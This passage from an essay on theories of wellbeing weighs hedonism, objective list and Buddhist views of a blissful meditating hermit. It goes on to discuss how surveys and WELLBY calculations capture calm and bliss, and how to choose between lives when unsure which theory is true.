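Hawkins distinguishes two reasons Polly may be worse off: she doesn't know the truth about her life, or the facts aren't as she wants them to be. She wanted to visit Japan, for example, but only had experiences like those of being there. Neither explanation gives a reason to think the hermit is worse off, because she knows the main facts about her life and, if absorption is all she wanted, the facts are as she wants them.

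Anyone who thinks the hermit's life falls short therefore needs a different reason from the one that makes Polly's life seem sad. They have to say that the hermit is missing some goods, even though she doesn't falsely believe she has them.

### The case for a list

Objective list theorists usually name several such goods. Hidalgo mentions friendship and community, knowledge, virtue, achievement, self-respect and the development of one's abilities, as well as pleasure. A simple version of the theory gives each good a weight and adds them up:

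V = (a × pleasure) + (b × friendship) + (c × knowledge) + …

The usual way to argue that a good beyond experience belongs in the function is to imagine taking it away while the person's experiences stay the same. Scanlon describes someone whose supposed friends secretly despise him. He never finds out, so his experiences are as good as if they liked him, but most people would say his life is going worse.

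This is a strong argument that real friendship is better for us than fake friendship, but it doesn't show that friendship is better than contented solitude. For that, we need to compare the hermit with a sociable woman who feels just as much pleasure. Many people would still prefer the sociable life, but the preference is probably weaker than in Scanlon's case, since nobody is deceiving the hermit. The comparison also depends on how much weight each good gets. If an hour of the hermit's bliss scores 9 and an ordinary sociable hour scores 5 for pleasure, friendship and the other goods must together add more than 4 points an hour to make the sociable life better.

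Critics of objective list theory complain that the list is arbitrary. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, says that the things that are good for him include sunshine, gothic architecture and mint chocolate chip ice cream. We can leave out the ice cream because it is good only for the pleasure it brings, but that doesn't explain why friendship and knowledge stay on the list. Perfectionists say that both develop human nature, but people are also naturally inclined to envy and deceit. Perfectionists therefore have to say which parts of our nature are worth developing, and may end up using the same list to decide.

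A list theorist can answer that every theory leaves something unexplained. Hidalgo describes hedonism as an objective list with only one item, and the hedonist can't explain why pleasure is good either, except by asking us to notice how it feels. That reply is fair, though people agree far more about pleasure than about anything else on the list.

The other common objection to objective list theories is that they imply that items on the list can benefit people who don't care about them at all. Suppose the hermit doesn't care about loving relationships. An objective list theorist has to say that a friend would still have been good for her, which sounds presumptuous.

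One way to avoid this is to count friendship only when the person enjoys it. Similarly, in van der Deijl's pluralistic experientialism, extra goods improve an experience only if it contains some pleasure.

Theunissen (2023) suggests instead, in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, that we live well by successfully pursuing worthwhile aims that suit our abilities, temperament and loves. Since different aims suit different people, the hermit might do very well without friends, provided absorption is a worthwhile aim. Critics and defenders would then have to argue about whether it is, which seems like the right question.

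### Kraut's reply to Nozick

Richard Kraut used to be a perfectionist, but in *The Quality of Life* (2018) he defends what he calls strong experientialism. Theunissen explains this as the view that only experiences are good for us in themselves, and that an experience is no less good for us because it is illusory. On this view, if your friends don't care about you but you never find out, their indifference doesn't affect the quality of your life.

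Kraut replies to Nozick that we underestimate how much a person in the experience machine does. Someone who listens to a concert follows the phrases, relates them to each other and responds to them. If the machine left this out, the experience wouldn't be like a real concert. The machine also can't give you the experience of having a thought without your having the thought, because these are the same thing. So if life in the machine really feels like ordinary life, people in it must be thinking and responding for themselves.

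This works well against the claim that people in the tank are completely passive. Theunissen objects that it doesn't work for activities with a standard of success. A listener may feel that she has grasped how a piece of music fits together and be wrong. A mathematician may have the same experience whether or not her proof is valid. Kraut accepts that her experience is just as good if the proof fails, but many mathematicians would care a great deal whether the proof was valid.

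Success often depends on other people as well. Theunissen compares a novelist who writes a great novel with one who composes the same novel in the machine. The first novel exists, so people can read it. If it moves them, she thinks the novelist's life has gone better, even if the novelist never hears about it.

Kraut argues against counting goods beyond experience, using the example of a mathematician who solves a hard problem in her sleep and has forgotten the solution by morning. Her achievement seems to do her no good, and Kraut concludes that the value of solving problems lies in the conscious experience of working on them. Theunissen replies that forgetting the proof would also be bad because she couldn't publish or use it. Even if an activity benefits us only when we are conscious of it, it doesn't follow that the benefit *is* the consciousness. This seems right, but it only blocks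 Kraut's conclusion and doesn't show that anything outside experience is good for the mathematician.

Kraut doesn't have to rate the hermit's life highly. If the best experiences involve rich mental activity, such as following a piece of music or exploring a proof, then a meditative absorption with hardly any content could be a poor experience even though it is blissful. Kraut's disagreement with Nozick doesn't apply here, because it is about illusion and the hermit is not under one.

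### Painful lives with everything else

The hermit has plenty of pleasure and little else. Pummer considers the opposite kind of life, with a lot of knowledge, friendship and achievement but no pleasure and much pain. He argues that such lives are a problem for pluralists, who hold that at least two kinds of thing are good in themselves for people.

There is plausibly a limit to how good a life with no pleasure and enough pain can be, however much knowledge it contains. Hedonism implies this limit, but a pluralist theory that simply adds up the goods does not, because enough knowledge would outweigh any finite amount of pain.

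The pluralist could add a threshold. Suppose that a life with no pleasure and 100 units of pain can never score above 50, while lives with less pain have no upper limit. Now suppose two people have the same enormous amount of knowledge and no pleasure, but one has 99.9 units of pain and the other has 100. The first life might score a million while the second stays at 50 or less. A tiny difference in pain would then make a difference of nearly a million points of welfare, which is very hard to believe.

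Treating the threshold as vague helps the pluralist only on a theory of vagueness on which there is no sharp threshold at all. The jump remains if there is a sharp threshold that we can't discover, or if there must be one but no fact about which one it is. Pummer leaves open whether a theory of the kind the pluralist needs is correct.

The pluralist might instead say that people in severe pain can't have much knowledge or friendship. That is often true of us, but a very long life could have all its pain in the first half and all its knowledge in the second. Pummer therefore considers a life with severe pain at every moment. He thinks we could take a happy, accomplished life and replace each pleasure with an equal pain while leaving the accomplishments in place. Many people will doubt this, since severe pain takes up most of a person's attention.

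A third option is to let the other goods add less and less as they accumulate. Pummer illustrates this with four painless lives in which those goods can never add more than 1,000 points.

| Life | Pleasure | Other goods | Points added by the other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 200 | 999 |
| Q | 100 | 5 | 300 |
| V | 100 | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |
| W | 100 | 500 | 999.99 |

Life P has 195 more units than Q and gains 699 points from them. Life V has almost 20 million more units than W and gains less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer finds it implausible that such a huge difference in goods should hardly matter.

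Finally, the pluralist can deny that pain limits how good a life can be. She would then have to say that enough knowledge could make a life of constant agony wonderful for the person living it.

Of these options, diminishing returns seem the least bad. Nobody has a clear idea of what 20 million units of friendship would be like, so our intuitions about life V are probably unreliable. Hedonists have a similar problem. Many of them want to say that faint pleasure, like the oyster's, can only add up to so much, but that requires either a threshold or a limit that Pummer would find just as implausible. He replies that the length of a pleasure matters more obviously than friendship or knowledge does. This reply is unlikely to persuade people who reject hedonism because of the oyster.

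Pummer's argument is also weaker against neutral equanimity than against pain. A wise person in the fourth jhana supposedly feels neither pleasure nor pain, so a limit on how good a painful life can be doesn't apply to her. To deny that her wisdom makes her life good, we would need the stronger principle that no life without pleasure can be good, and Pummer acknowledges that philosophers disagree about that.

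### Awakening as a perfected character

Some scholars of Buddhist ethics think that awakening is good for a person because of what she becomes. Damien Keown compares nirvana with Aristotle's idea of human flourishing and takes nirvana to consist in perfected virtue and understanding. Barbra Clayton emphasises the role of virtue in Śāntideva's ethics. Charles Goodman interprets Buddhist ethics as mainly about consequences, but he counts both virtue and happiness as good in themselves.

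On readings like these, the hermit has missed the point of her practice unless the bliss has made her wiser or more compassionate. Such readings fit the texts' warnings about attachment to pleasant states, but hedonists can explain those warnings too, by pointing to the harm attachment does.

Two other scholars doubt that the texts settle the matter. Stephen Harris, whom Hidalgo quotes, thinks the texts "underdetermine" which theory of welfare ancient Indian Buddhists would have accepted. Christopher Gowans thinks Buddhists said a lot about wellbeing but had little need for a philosophical account of it, because their aims were practical. He believes their views probably rule out desire theories but are compatible with objective list theories and with theories on which we flourish by fulfilling our nature.

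If Harris and Gowans are right, a Buddhist can't decide how good the hermit's life is just by citing scripture. Hidalgo thinks Abhidharma settles the question in favour of hedonism, so he needs an answer to Nozick.

### Whether having no self answers Nozick

Hidalgo answers that we can't get what Nozick says we want even outside the machine. Wanting to do things and to be a certain sort of person assumes a lasting self who acts and has a character, and Buddhists deny that such a self exists. The desire is like wanting the angles of a triangle to add up to 200 degrees. Nobody can satisfy it anywhere, so it gives us no reason to stay out of the machine.

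He treats contact with reality similarly. According to Abhidharma, the tables and people we seem to see are not ultimately real, so ordinary life is already an illusion. We can learn this through introspection and argument, which we could do just as well in the machine.

The last point is good but limited. A person in the tank could correctly notice that her feelings come and go, but she couldn't discover by introspection whether her husband exists.

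The argument also seems to prove too much. By Hidalgo's reasoning, a father who learns that the daughter he raised was a simulation has lost nothing that other fathers have, because daughters are composites and nobody ever has a real one. The same reasoning would excuse every deception in ordinary life, including that of Scanlon's false friends. We have reason to doubt a theory that can't distinguish having a daughter from hallucinating one.

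Hidalgo could say that daughters exist conventionally, but his own test for truth makes this difficult. He tests a belief by whether it promotes wellbeing, so the father's belief in his simulated daughter seems to count as true, because it made him happy.

Abhidharma may have a better way to distinguish life inside the experience machine from life outside it, because it counts pains among the simple properties that are ultimately real. A father who comforts his daughter outside the machine relieves real pain, but if the simulated daughter feels nothing, there is no pain to relieve. So the two cases differ even if selves don't exist. A hedonist can add that they differ only in how much good the father does for others, and that his own life goes equally well in both.

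Hidalgo's reply addresses our desires to act, to be someone and to be in touch with reality. The comparison between Molly and Polly doesn't rely on those desires, since we only judge which life went better. Hidalgo acknowledges that critics may find another argument against the machine, and the comparison looks like one.

### Bliss without insight, and insight without bliss

Meditators often distinguish absorption from insight, by which they mean seeing how the mind works, for instance that feelings don't last or that there is no fixed self behind them. Suppose one practitioner has years of bliss but learns nothing from it, while another gains deep insight but her feelings stay neutral.

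| View | Bliss without insight | Insight without bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | As good for her as the same bliss with insight | Worth nothing to her |
| Kraut's experientialism | Good, though perhaps less so if the experience has little content | Good if the experience of understanding is rich |
| Preference theory | Good if she wants bliss | Good if she wants insight |
| Objective list theory | Good, but she is missing something | Good, but she is missing something |
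| Perfectionism | Good only as far as it develops her abilities | Possibly most of what matters |

For an objective list theorist, the second practitioner benefits only if her insight is true, since a false belief isn't knowledge. Buddhists report discovering that there is no self, while some Hindu contemplatives report discovering a self that never changes, so at least one group must be wrong. Kraut can count both groups' experiences as welfare, but anyone who wants to count insight as knowledge must first decide who is right about the self.

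## Choosing questions and units that register calm and bliss

Researchers who measure wellbeing ask people to rate their own lives or feelings, and rarely check whether a meditator's insight is true. The wording of the questions matters because a question that suits one theory of welfare may miss an hour of bliss or a year of calm.

### What the questionnaires ask

| Measure | Typical question | Theory it suits | Meditative states it misses |
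|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life? | Preference theory about whole lives | Any state that doesn't change the person's opinion of her life |
| Mood scale | How often have you felt cheerful, or sad, this month? | Hedonism | Calm, if all the pleasant words are energetic; the strength of bliss, if the scale covers only frequency |
| Moment-by-moment sampling | How do you feel right now? | Hedonism | Deep absorption and cessation, because the person can't answer |
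| Purpose and growth | Do you feel in charge of your situation? | Objective list theory, perfectionism | Bliss and calm, unless they also change how the person functions |

People seem to answer a life-satisfaction question partly by comparing their life with what they want from it. A meditator whose only ambition is enlightenment might therefore rate her life 4 out of 10 despite spending hours in bliss every day. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which tells British officials how to assess policies, warns that a one-off event such as a cinema trip probably won't affect the answers unless the survey comes very soon afterwards. The same is probably true of a single hour of jhana.

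Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, designed a more direct measure for preference theory. Participants list the six things they most want in life and rate from 1 to 7 how far they are fulfilling each. Their score is the average of these ratings. Most listed things like family, health, money and love, and few listed spiritual goals. Someone who enjoys jhana enormously but often forgets about it, as Cammarata does, probably wouldn't list it, so it would add nothing to their score.

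Mood scales come closer to measuring what a hedonist cares about, but their results depend heavily on which words they include. Margolis and colleagues adapted a nine-item scale, adding "peaceful/serene", "relaxed/calm" and "dull/bored" to cover more low-energy feelings. A meditator who rates herself 3 out of 7 for "enthusiastic" and "joyful" and 7 for "calm" and "peaceful" would average 3 on a scale with only the energetic words and 5 on a scale with all four.

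Even a scale that includes calm can miss how strong a feeling is. *Optimizing Well-Being* (Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff, 2002) used a survey that asked how much of the past 30 days people had felt, for example, "calm and peaceful" or "extremely happy", from none of the time to all of it. Someone who was extremely happy for an hour a day would give the same answer whether the happiness came from a good dinner or the second jhana, even if the jhana felt much stronger.

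In moment-by-moment sampling, researchers prompt people at random times, usually by phone, and ask how they feel right then. This suits hedonism best, since people don't have to remember a month or sum up a life. But a prompt can end an absorption, and someone in a very deep one may not notice it. With five prompts a day for two weeks, a person who spends one of her 16 waking hours in jhana would get about four of her 70 prompts during it. If she missed all four, the researchers would have no record of her best hours. They could instead collect a rating from her right after each session and weight it by the session's length. That wouldn't work for cessation, because she feels nothing during it.

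The best-known scale of purpose and growth is Carol Ryff's Psychological Well-Being Scale. It covers self-acceptance, good relationships, autonomy, purpose in life, personal growth and "environmental mastery" (the ability to shape one's surroundings to suit one's needs). The hermit from the last section would probably score high on self-acceptance and low on relationships, and her bliss wouldn't directly affect either score.

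An objective list theorist could also object that people rate themselves on the scale, so Scanlon's man with the false friends would get the same score as someone whose friends were real.

### Surveys of calm and balance

The World Happiness Report, an annual publication on wellbeing around the world, says that Western researchers have tended to ignore calm, peace and harmony. Gallup's World Poll, a large international survey, had asked about energetic good feelings such as enjoyment. In 2019 Gallup began working with a Japanese foundation on questions that would reflect other traditions. According to the report, the group drew up nine topics and gave low-energy positive emotions the highest priority.

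*Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*, a chapter of the 2022 report, gives the results from 2020. Gallup asked people whether the various aspects of their life were in balance, whether they felt at peace with their life and whether they had felt calm during a lot of the previous day. It also asked, "Would you rather live an exciting life or a calm life?" Worldwide, 74.3% chose the calm life and 17.4% the exciting one, and most of the rest said both.

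This is evidence that calm also appeals to people who aren't monks and to people outside Asia. But "calm" could easily mean a life without war, debt or illness, which is very different from equanimity in meditation. People in poorer countries were somewhat more likely to prefer a calm life, as we would expect if many of them wanted security. Vietnam had the highest share of people who had felt calm the day before (94.7%) and the lowest share who preferred a calm life (37.5%), perhaps because people who already have plenty of calm want some excitement.

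The researchers also tested how well the answers predicted life evaluation, which Gallup measures by asking people to place their life on a ladder from 0 to 10. The right-hand column below shows the difference in life evaluation between people who said yes and people who said no, after adjusting for factors such as income, health and friends. The estimates come from a model of 95,182 people in 113 countries.

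| Question | Correlation with life evaluation | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Is your life in balance? | 0.25 | 0.37 points |
| Are you at peace with your life? | 0.25 | 0.46 points |
| Were you calm for a lot of yesterday? | 0.11 | 0.02 points |

Balance and peace each had a higher correlation with life evaluation than income did (0.22). Feeling calm yesterday was much more weakly associated with life evaluation. The chapter's text describes all these items as statistically significant predictors, but the figure for calm is smaller than its margin of error.

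The 0.11 doesn't show that calm does little for people, because the model also adjusts for worry, stress and enjoyment, which removes much of what a calm day might contribute. People judge their whole lives when they answer the questions about balance and peace, as they do with the ladder, so it isn't surprising that their answers are similar. More importantly, we can't use the ladder to measure how valuable calm is unless we already accept that life evaluation is what matters. A hedonist or a tranquilist could conclude from the same 0.11 that life evaluation is a poor measure of how people's days go.

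Gallup asked about balance again in 2022, in 142 countries. PR Newswire's *Four Out of Five Worldwide Frequently Feel in Harmony With Others* reports that 59% said their lives were in balance and 39% said they weren't, while 80% always or often felt in harmony with other people. A Gallup partner quoted in a copy of the release says that calmness is now a permanent part of the poll's core questions on emotion. This will help researchers track everyday calm over time, but a yes-or-no question about "a lot of the day" still can't distinguish ordinary calm from the fourth jhana.

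### Whether pleasure and purpose are separate

Psychologists often call satisfaction and good mood "hedonic" wellbeing, and purpose and growth "eudaimonic" wellbeing, after Aristotle's word for flourishing. Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King (2008) argued in *Reconsidering happiness* that this distinction has drawbacks. The Center for the Advancement of Well-Being at George Mason University takes the research to suggest that the two are not very different, at least as researchers measure them, because a person's score on one strongly predicts their score on the other. If that is right, a researcher could save time by asking about only one.

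Keyes and colleagues tested this with 3,032 Americans aged 25 to 74. Scores for satisfaction and mood correlated at 0.59 with scores on Ryff's six dimensions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Short questionnaires contain a lot of random error, which makes correlations look lower than they are. In a model that allowed for this error, the correlation was 0.84.

Even so, a model with two related kinds of wellbeing fitted the answers better than a model with only one, with misfit scores of 212 and 362 respectively (lower is better). The score fell to 137 when self-acceptance and environmental mastery could reflect both kinds. Keyes and colleagues preferred the version that assigned each dimension to one kind, partly because it keeps the two research traditions apart. That makes their results easier to describe, but it isn't evidence that the two kinds are separate.

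Other studies have found lower correlations. *Measuring well-being* (2017) cites work with Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples in which no correlation between the underlying kinds of wellbeing exceeded 0.71. Margolis and colleagues surveyed 1,213 people in three studies and, after correcting for random error, found that mood correlated at 0.76 with Ryff's scale but only 0.62 with a scale they wrote to match what philosophers mean by flourishing. Some of the overlap between mood and Ryff's scale arises because, as they point out, the scale includes statements that are partly about mood, such as "The demands of everyday life often get me down".

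Flattering self-descriptions may also raise the correlation between mood and flourishing scores. In the same studies, the tendency to describe oneself in socially desirable ways correlated with both mood (0.49) and flourishing (0.48). If that tendency were the only thing the two scores had in common, it would produce a correlation of about 0.24 between them (0.49 × 0.48).

The two kinds of wellbeing also go with different traits. Open-minded people scored much higher on flourishing (0.45) but barely higher on mood (0.12), so a researcher who measured only mood would conclude that open-mindedness hardly matters to wellbeing.

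But the main reply to the sceptics doesn't depend on the exact figures. Two things can be closely correlated and still be distinct, as height and foot size are. A correlation also describes only the people sampled, and these samples probably included very few people who spend hours a day in absorption. Margolis and colleagues give the example of a self-flagellating monk who is completely satisfied with an unpleasant, unproductive life. The hermit is another such case. To measure the welfare of people like these, we need to ask about pleasure and purpose separately, even if one question would do for most of the population.

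None of this shows that purpose is good in itself. A hedonist can accept that purpose and pleasure are separate and still say that purpose is valuable only because it tends to make life more pleasant.

### A unit for comparing benefits

Governments and charities need to compare very different projects, and some of them use the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year:

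WELLBYs = points gained × people × years

If a meditation course raised the life satisfaction of 500 people by 0.2 points for two years, it would produce 200 WELLBYs. HM Treasury recommends valuing each one at £13,000 in 2019 prices, which makes the course worth £2.6 million. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gives a newer figure of £15,920 in 2024 prices.

The sum gives everyone equal weight and, as What Works Wellbeing (2020) explains, every point on the scale equal value. HM Treasury acknowledges that such studies typically assume that going from 3 to 4 does a person as much good as going from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody. These assumptions are convenient but not obviously true.

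The WELLBY can also understate the benefits of meditation because its scale stops at 10. Someone who starts at 8 can gain at most 2 WELLBYs a year, however much meditation helps her. Average life satisfaction in the survey Keyes and colleagues used was 7.7, so a typical participant could gain at most 2.3 points.

A ceiling on the scale does little harm in many policy decisions. A health service choosing between treatments for depression mostly deals with people who are well below the top. The ceiling matters much more to someone who wants to know how good the best states are, because it fixes the highest possible rating before anyone has collected any data.

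### One hour in sixteen

The Happier Lives Institute says that a WELLBY often uses life satisfaction, but not always, so we could try to build one from how people feel over the day. Imagine someone whose waking hours are all at level 6. She then starts spending one of her 16 waking hours in absorption, and the other 15 stay as they were. If the absorption is at level *s*, her daily average rises by:

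(*s* − 6) / 16

| Level of the absorption | Daily average | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the cap) | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 (five times her usual level) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 (ten times her usual level) | 9.4 | 3.4 |

With the cap, her hour of bliss raises her average modestly, about as much as the meditation course did. Without it, the same hour could raise her average more than moving every waking hour from 6 to 9 would. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the cap can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

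"Ten times as good" also has no definite meaning until we specify which point on the scale is neutral. The 60 in the table is based on 0 being the point where an experience is worth nothing. If a neutral hour is instead at 5, with bad hours below it, her usual level is only 1 point above neutral, and an hour ten times as good is 10 points above it, at 15. Her average then rises by about 0.6 rather than 3.4, even though she has described her meditation in the same way.

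Some advocates of jhana suspect that the steps on the scale get bigger towards the top. *Jhana meditation*, an essay submitted to a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says that the benefits of meditation could be enormous if the pleasantness of experience "follows a logarithmic function". The Richter scale works this way, with each step multiplying the size of the earthquake. Suppose each point on the wellbeing scale doubles how good an hour is. An hour at 10 is then worth 16 hours at 6, so a single hour of absorption nearly doubles the value of a day otherwise spent at 6, without anyone going above the cap. This would also break the rule that every point counts the same. The essay doesn't show that the scale works this way, and it was written to attract funding for jhana research.

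### What would justify going above the cap

A meditator who rates an experience at 60 has given us little information unless her choices show that she treats the number as a quantity. If an ordinary hour is worth 6, an hour of dreamless sleep 0 and an hour of absorption 60, then one hour of absorption followed by nine hours of dreamless sleep is worth as much as ten ordinary waking hours. Researchers could ask her to imagine a long flight with nothing useful to do, and ask how many ordinary hours she would sleep through to have the hour of absorption. If she would give up only two, the absorption is worth three ordinary hours to her, the two she sleeps through and the one it replaces, or 18 points.

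Her comparisons should also be consistent. Suppose she says an hour of her favourite music is twice as good as an ordinary hour, and an hour of absorption is five times as good as the music. She should then say absorption is ten times as good as an ordinary hour. If she says a hundred times, her numbers probably reflect little more than enthusiasm.

We would have stronger evidence if many people gave consistent answers soon after meditative absorption, including people whose teachers had never told them how good it would be. Real choices would be better evidence than imagined ones, as long as people chose the absorption for how it felt.

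People can usually say which of two experiences felt better, but it isn't clear that they can perceive *how many times* better. This uncertainty and the weaknesses of the reports already described are reasons not to take the numbers straight from introspection.

Van der Deijl raises a problem that also affects the ordinary scale. He argues that ratings are useful only if people's errors follow no pattern, and he thinks the errors do follow one when people have had very different kinds of experience. His main example is parents and the childless, because people without children can't fully judge what they are missing. By the same reasoning, a person who has never been in jhana may put the top of the scale at the best thing she knows, perhaps falling in love.

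Meditation could look harmful if it changes how people use a rating scale. Suppose a beginner rates her evenings 6. A year later she has experienced jhana, moves the top of her scale up to match and rates the same sort of evening 4, even though it feels no different. A before-and-after study would record a loss of 2 points. Researchers could ask her at the end of the year to rate her old evenings again on her new scale, but that would rely on her memory of how they felt. They could also ask her to rate a fixed set of everyday experiences, such as a hot shower or a headache, at the start and end of the year. If all her ratings fell together, the cause would probably be a change in how she uses the scale.

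Removing the cap also lets whoever reports the largest number largely determine the average. If 99 people rate their day 6 and one person rates hers 10,000, the average is about 106. With a cap, one person's exaggeration can move the average of a hundred people by only a fraction of a point. That protection would be worth having even if everyone were honest, and more so if people could be trained to give high answers.

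A compromise is to keep the 0 to 10 scale for general population surveys and collect the trade-offs separately from people who know the states well. An analyst could then publish the result both with the cap and with two or three multipliers, so readers could see how much it depends on them.

She would have to treat suffering the same way. The worst pains may be as far below an ordinary bad day as bliss is above an ordinary good one, and a scale that stops at 0 can't show this either. If an hour of absorption can score 60, an hour of agony might score −60 or far lower, and the case for spending money on pain relief could grow as much as the case for teaching jhana.

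## Combining the accounts when none is certain

A hedonist and an objective list theorist can accept the same data about a meditator's life and still disagree greatly about how much welfare it contains, so better measurements won't make the theories agree. Someone who finds both theories plausible could adopt a single theory on which several things are good for people, or she could remain unsure which theory is right and try to make sensible decisions despite the uncertainty.

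### Several goods or several theories

A hybrid theory holds that more than one kind of thing is good for a person. Van der Deijl's view, for example, holds that compassion and novelty can add to pleasure. Someone who accepts a hybrid theory can be certain that pleasure and friendship both matter, whereas someone undecided between hedonism and a theory that only friendship matters thinks one of the two is worth nothing in itself but doesn't know which.

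A hybrid theorist, who thinks pleasure and friendship both count as welfare, might give each a weight of one half. So might a person with 50% credence (degree of confidence) in hedonism, which counts only pleasure, and 50% in a theory that counts only friendship. A convincing argument for hedonism would move the uncertain person's credence in it towards 100% and the weight she gives friendship towards zero, but the hybrid theorist would have to give up her theory to accept it.

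A hybrid can also make one good depend on another. Suppose friendship counts only when the person enjoys it. Someone who sees her loyal friends but never enjoys their company then gains nothing from them. An average of the two simpler theories, one counting only enjoyment and the other only friendship, would still count her friendships at half value, because her lack of enjoyment is irrelevant under the second theory.

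Accepting a hybrid account doesn't remove the uncertainty. Few people who think pleasure and friendship both matter are sure how much weight to give each, and most would admit that hedonism might be true.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should take this sort of doubt into account even when only their own welfare is at stake. They imagine Charlie, who firmly believes in hedonism but gives significant credence to objective list theory. An experience machine would make his life slightly more pleasant, but he would lose his real friendships and achievements. They think he shouldn't plug in, even if hedonism is true, because he would risk a lot for a small gain.

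The philosopher Brian Weatherson denies that doubts of this kind matter. His example is Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob won't enjoy the art, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a gallery visit takes time Bob could spend on something he enjoys. If he instead had two equally long and tiring routes home, and only one passed beautiful buildings, it would make sense to take that one. This seems right, since he would give up nothing by taking it.

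The simplest way to handle the uncertainty is to follow the theory you think most likely, but the result then depends on how you divide up the theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in hedonism and 60% in objective list theory, so she follows objective list theory. She then notices that list theorists disagree about whether friendship must be enjoyable to count, and splits her 60% evenly between the two versions. With each version at 30%, hedonism is now the theory she thinks most likely, although she has no new reason to believe it.

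MacAskill and colleagues instead recommend maximising expected value, at least when the theories' scores are comparable. We multiply each theory's score for an option by our credence in the theory and add up the results:

V = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + …

This is how decision theorists usually treat ordinary uncertainty, such as whether it will rain.

### Three lives

Suppose a woman is choosing between three lives. In the busy life she has a demanding career, many friends, frequent thrills and a lot of craving. As a hermit she spends most of her waking hours in blissful absorption. As a calm householder she has a family and a modest job, meditates daily and rarely feels anything intense. The scores are invented.

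| Theory | Busy life | Absorbed hermit | Calm householder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 25 | 58 | 16 |
| Tranquilism | −30 | −3 | −4 |
| Preference theory | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Objective list theory | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 3.25 | 15.25 | 7 |

With 25% credence in each theory, the hermit wins easily, mainly because the hedonist scores are so spread out. A hedonist could just as well have written 2.5, 5.8 and 1.6, keeping the order of the lives and the relative sizes of the gaps, as someone might measure a table in metres instead of centimetres. The averages would then be −2.4 for the busy life, 2.2 for the hermit and 3.4 for the householder, so the householder would win.

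One problem is how to compare units of value between two theories. We might try to solve it by finding something that is good according to both. Hedonists and most objective list theorists think pleasure is good, so we could set an hour of pleasure to the same value on both theories. This wouldn't work for tranquilism, which gives pleasure no value of its own.

Even where two theories seem to agree, the exchange rate between their units may vary. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two views about extending lives. Utilitarians count every extra year equally, while prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less, for example by valuing a life at the square root of its length. Both agree that helping two people of the same age is twice as good as helping one. If a 16-year-old gains nine more years of life, the gain is 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian,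 so one prioritarian unit seems to equal nine utilitarian units. If a 64-year-old gains nine years, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal about 17 utilitarian units. An exchange rate based on an hour of pleasure would vary in the same way for a list theorist who thinks that extra pleasure matters less and less.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) treats the lack of a common unit of value as a reason to doubt that uncertainty about ethics works like uncertainty about the weather. Someone betting on the weather can measure every outcome in dollars, but no single unit covers both bliss and friendship.

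### Giving each theory the same range

If no true exchange rate exists, we can at least stop the size of the numbers from deciding the matter. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. Hedonist scores run from 16 to 58, so we subtract 16 from each and divide by 42. Doing the same for the other theories gives:

| Theory | Busy life | Absorbed hermit | Calm householder |
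|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.21 | 1 | 0 |
| Tranquilism | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Preference theory | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Objective list theory | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Now the householder's life ranks first, although it isn't the best on any of the four theories. It is only just behind the best life on three of them, whereas each of the other lives is the worst on at least one.

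A standard case discussed by Kaczmarek and colleagues makes it look more reasonable to choose a life you know isn't the best. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all of them, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither kills ten. You know that blocking neither isn't best, but doing anything else would be reckless. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar case about welfare. Rebecca is torn between pleasure and self-realisation, and can have nearly the maximum of both by giving up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Her compromise is much easier to accept than the householder's, since the householder has the least pleasure of the three.

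The hermit would overtake the householder if the woman were more confident in hedonism. Suppose her credence in hedonism is *p* and she divides the rest equally among the other three theories. The hermit's lead under hedonism is then worth *p*, and the householder's combined lead under the others is worth about 1.63 × (1 − *p*)/3. These are equal when *p* is about 35%, compared with only about 7% using the raw scores.

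Rescaling limits the effect of exaggeration, as a cap on a rating scale does. If the hermit's bliss scored 5,800 instead of 58, she would come out ahead on the raw averages for anyone with more than about 0.05% credence in hedonism. After rescaling, her average is 0.50 with either score. But if her bliss really is a hundred times better than a score of 58 implies, rescaling discards that important fact.

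### Variance and "equal say"

Lockhart's method depends only on each theory's extreme scores, so it can give an unlikely theory enormous influence. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view that sorts actions into only two classes, permissible and forbidden. If she equalises the ranges, telling a lie becomes as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so under Lockhart's method she must not lie to a murderer, even to save her family. A theory of welfare that divided all lives into awakened and wasted would gain the same kind of influence.

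MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. To do this, we subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The hedonist scores have a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of about 18, so the hermit's 58 becomes about 1.4. With equal credence, the averages are 0.19 for the householder, −0.02 for the busy life and −0.17 for the hermit. The order is the same as before, and the hermit again overtakes the householder at about 35% credence in hedonism.

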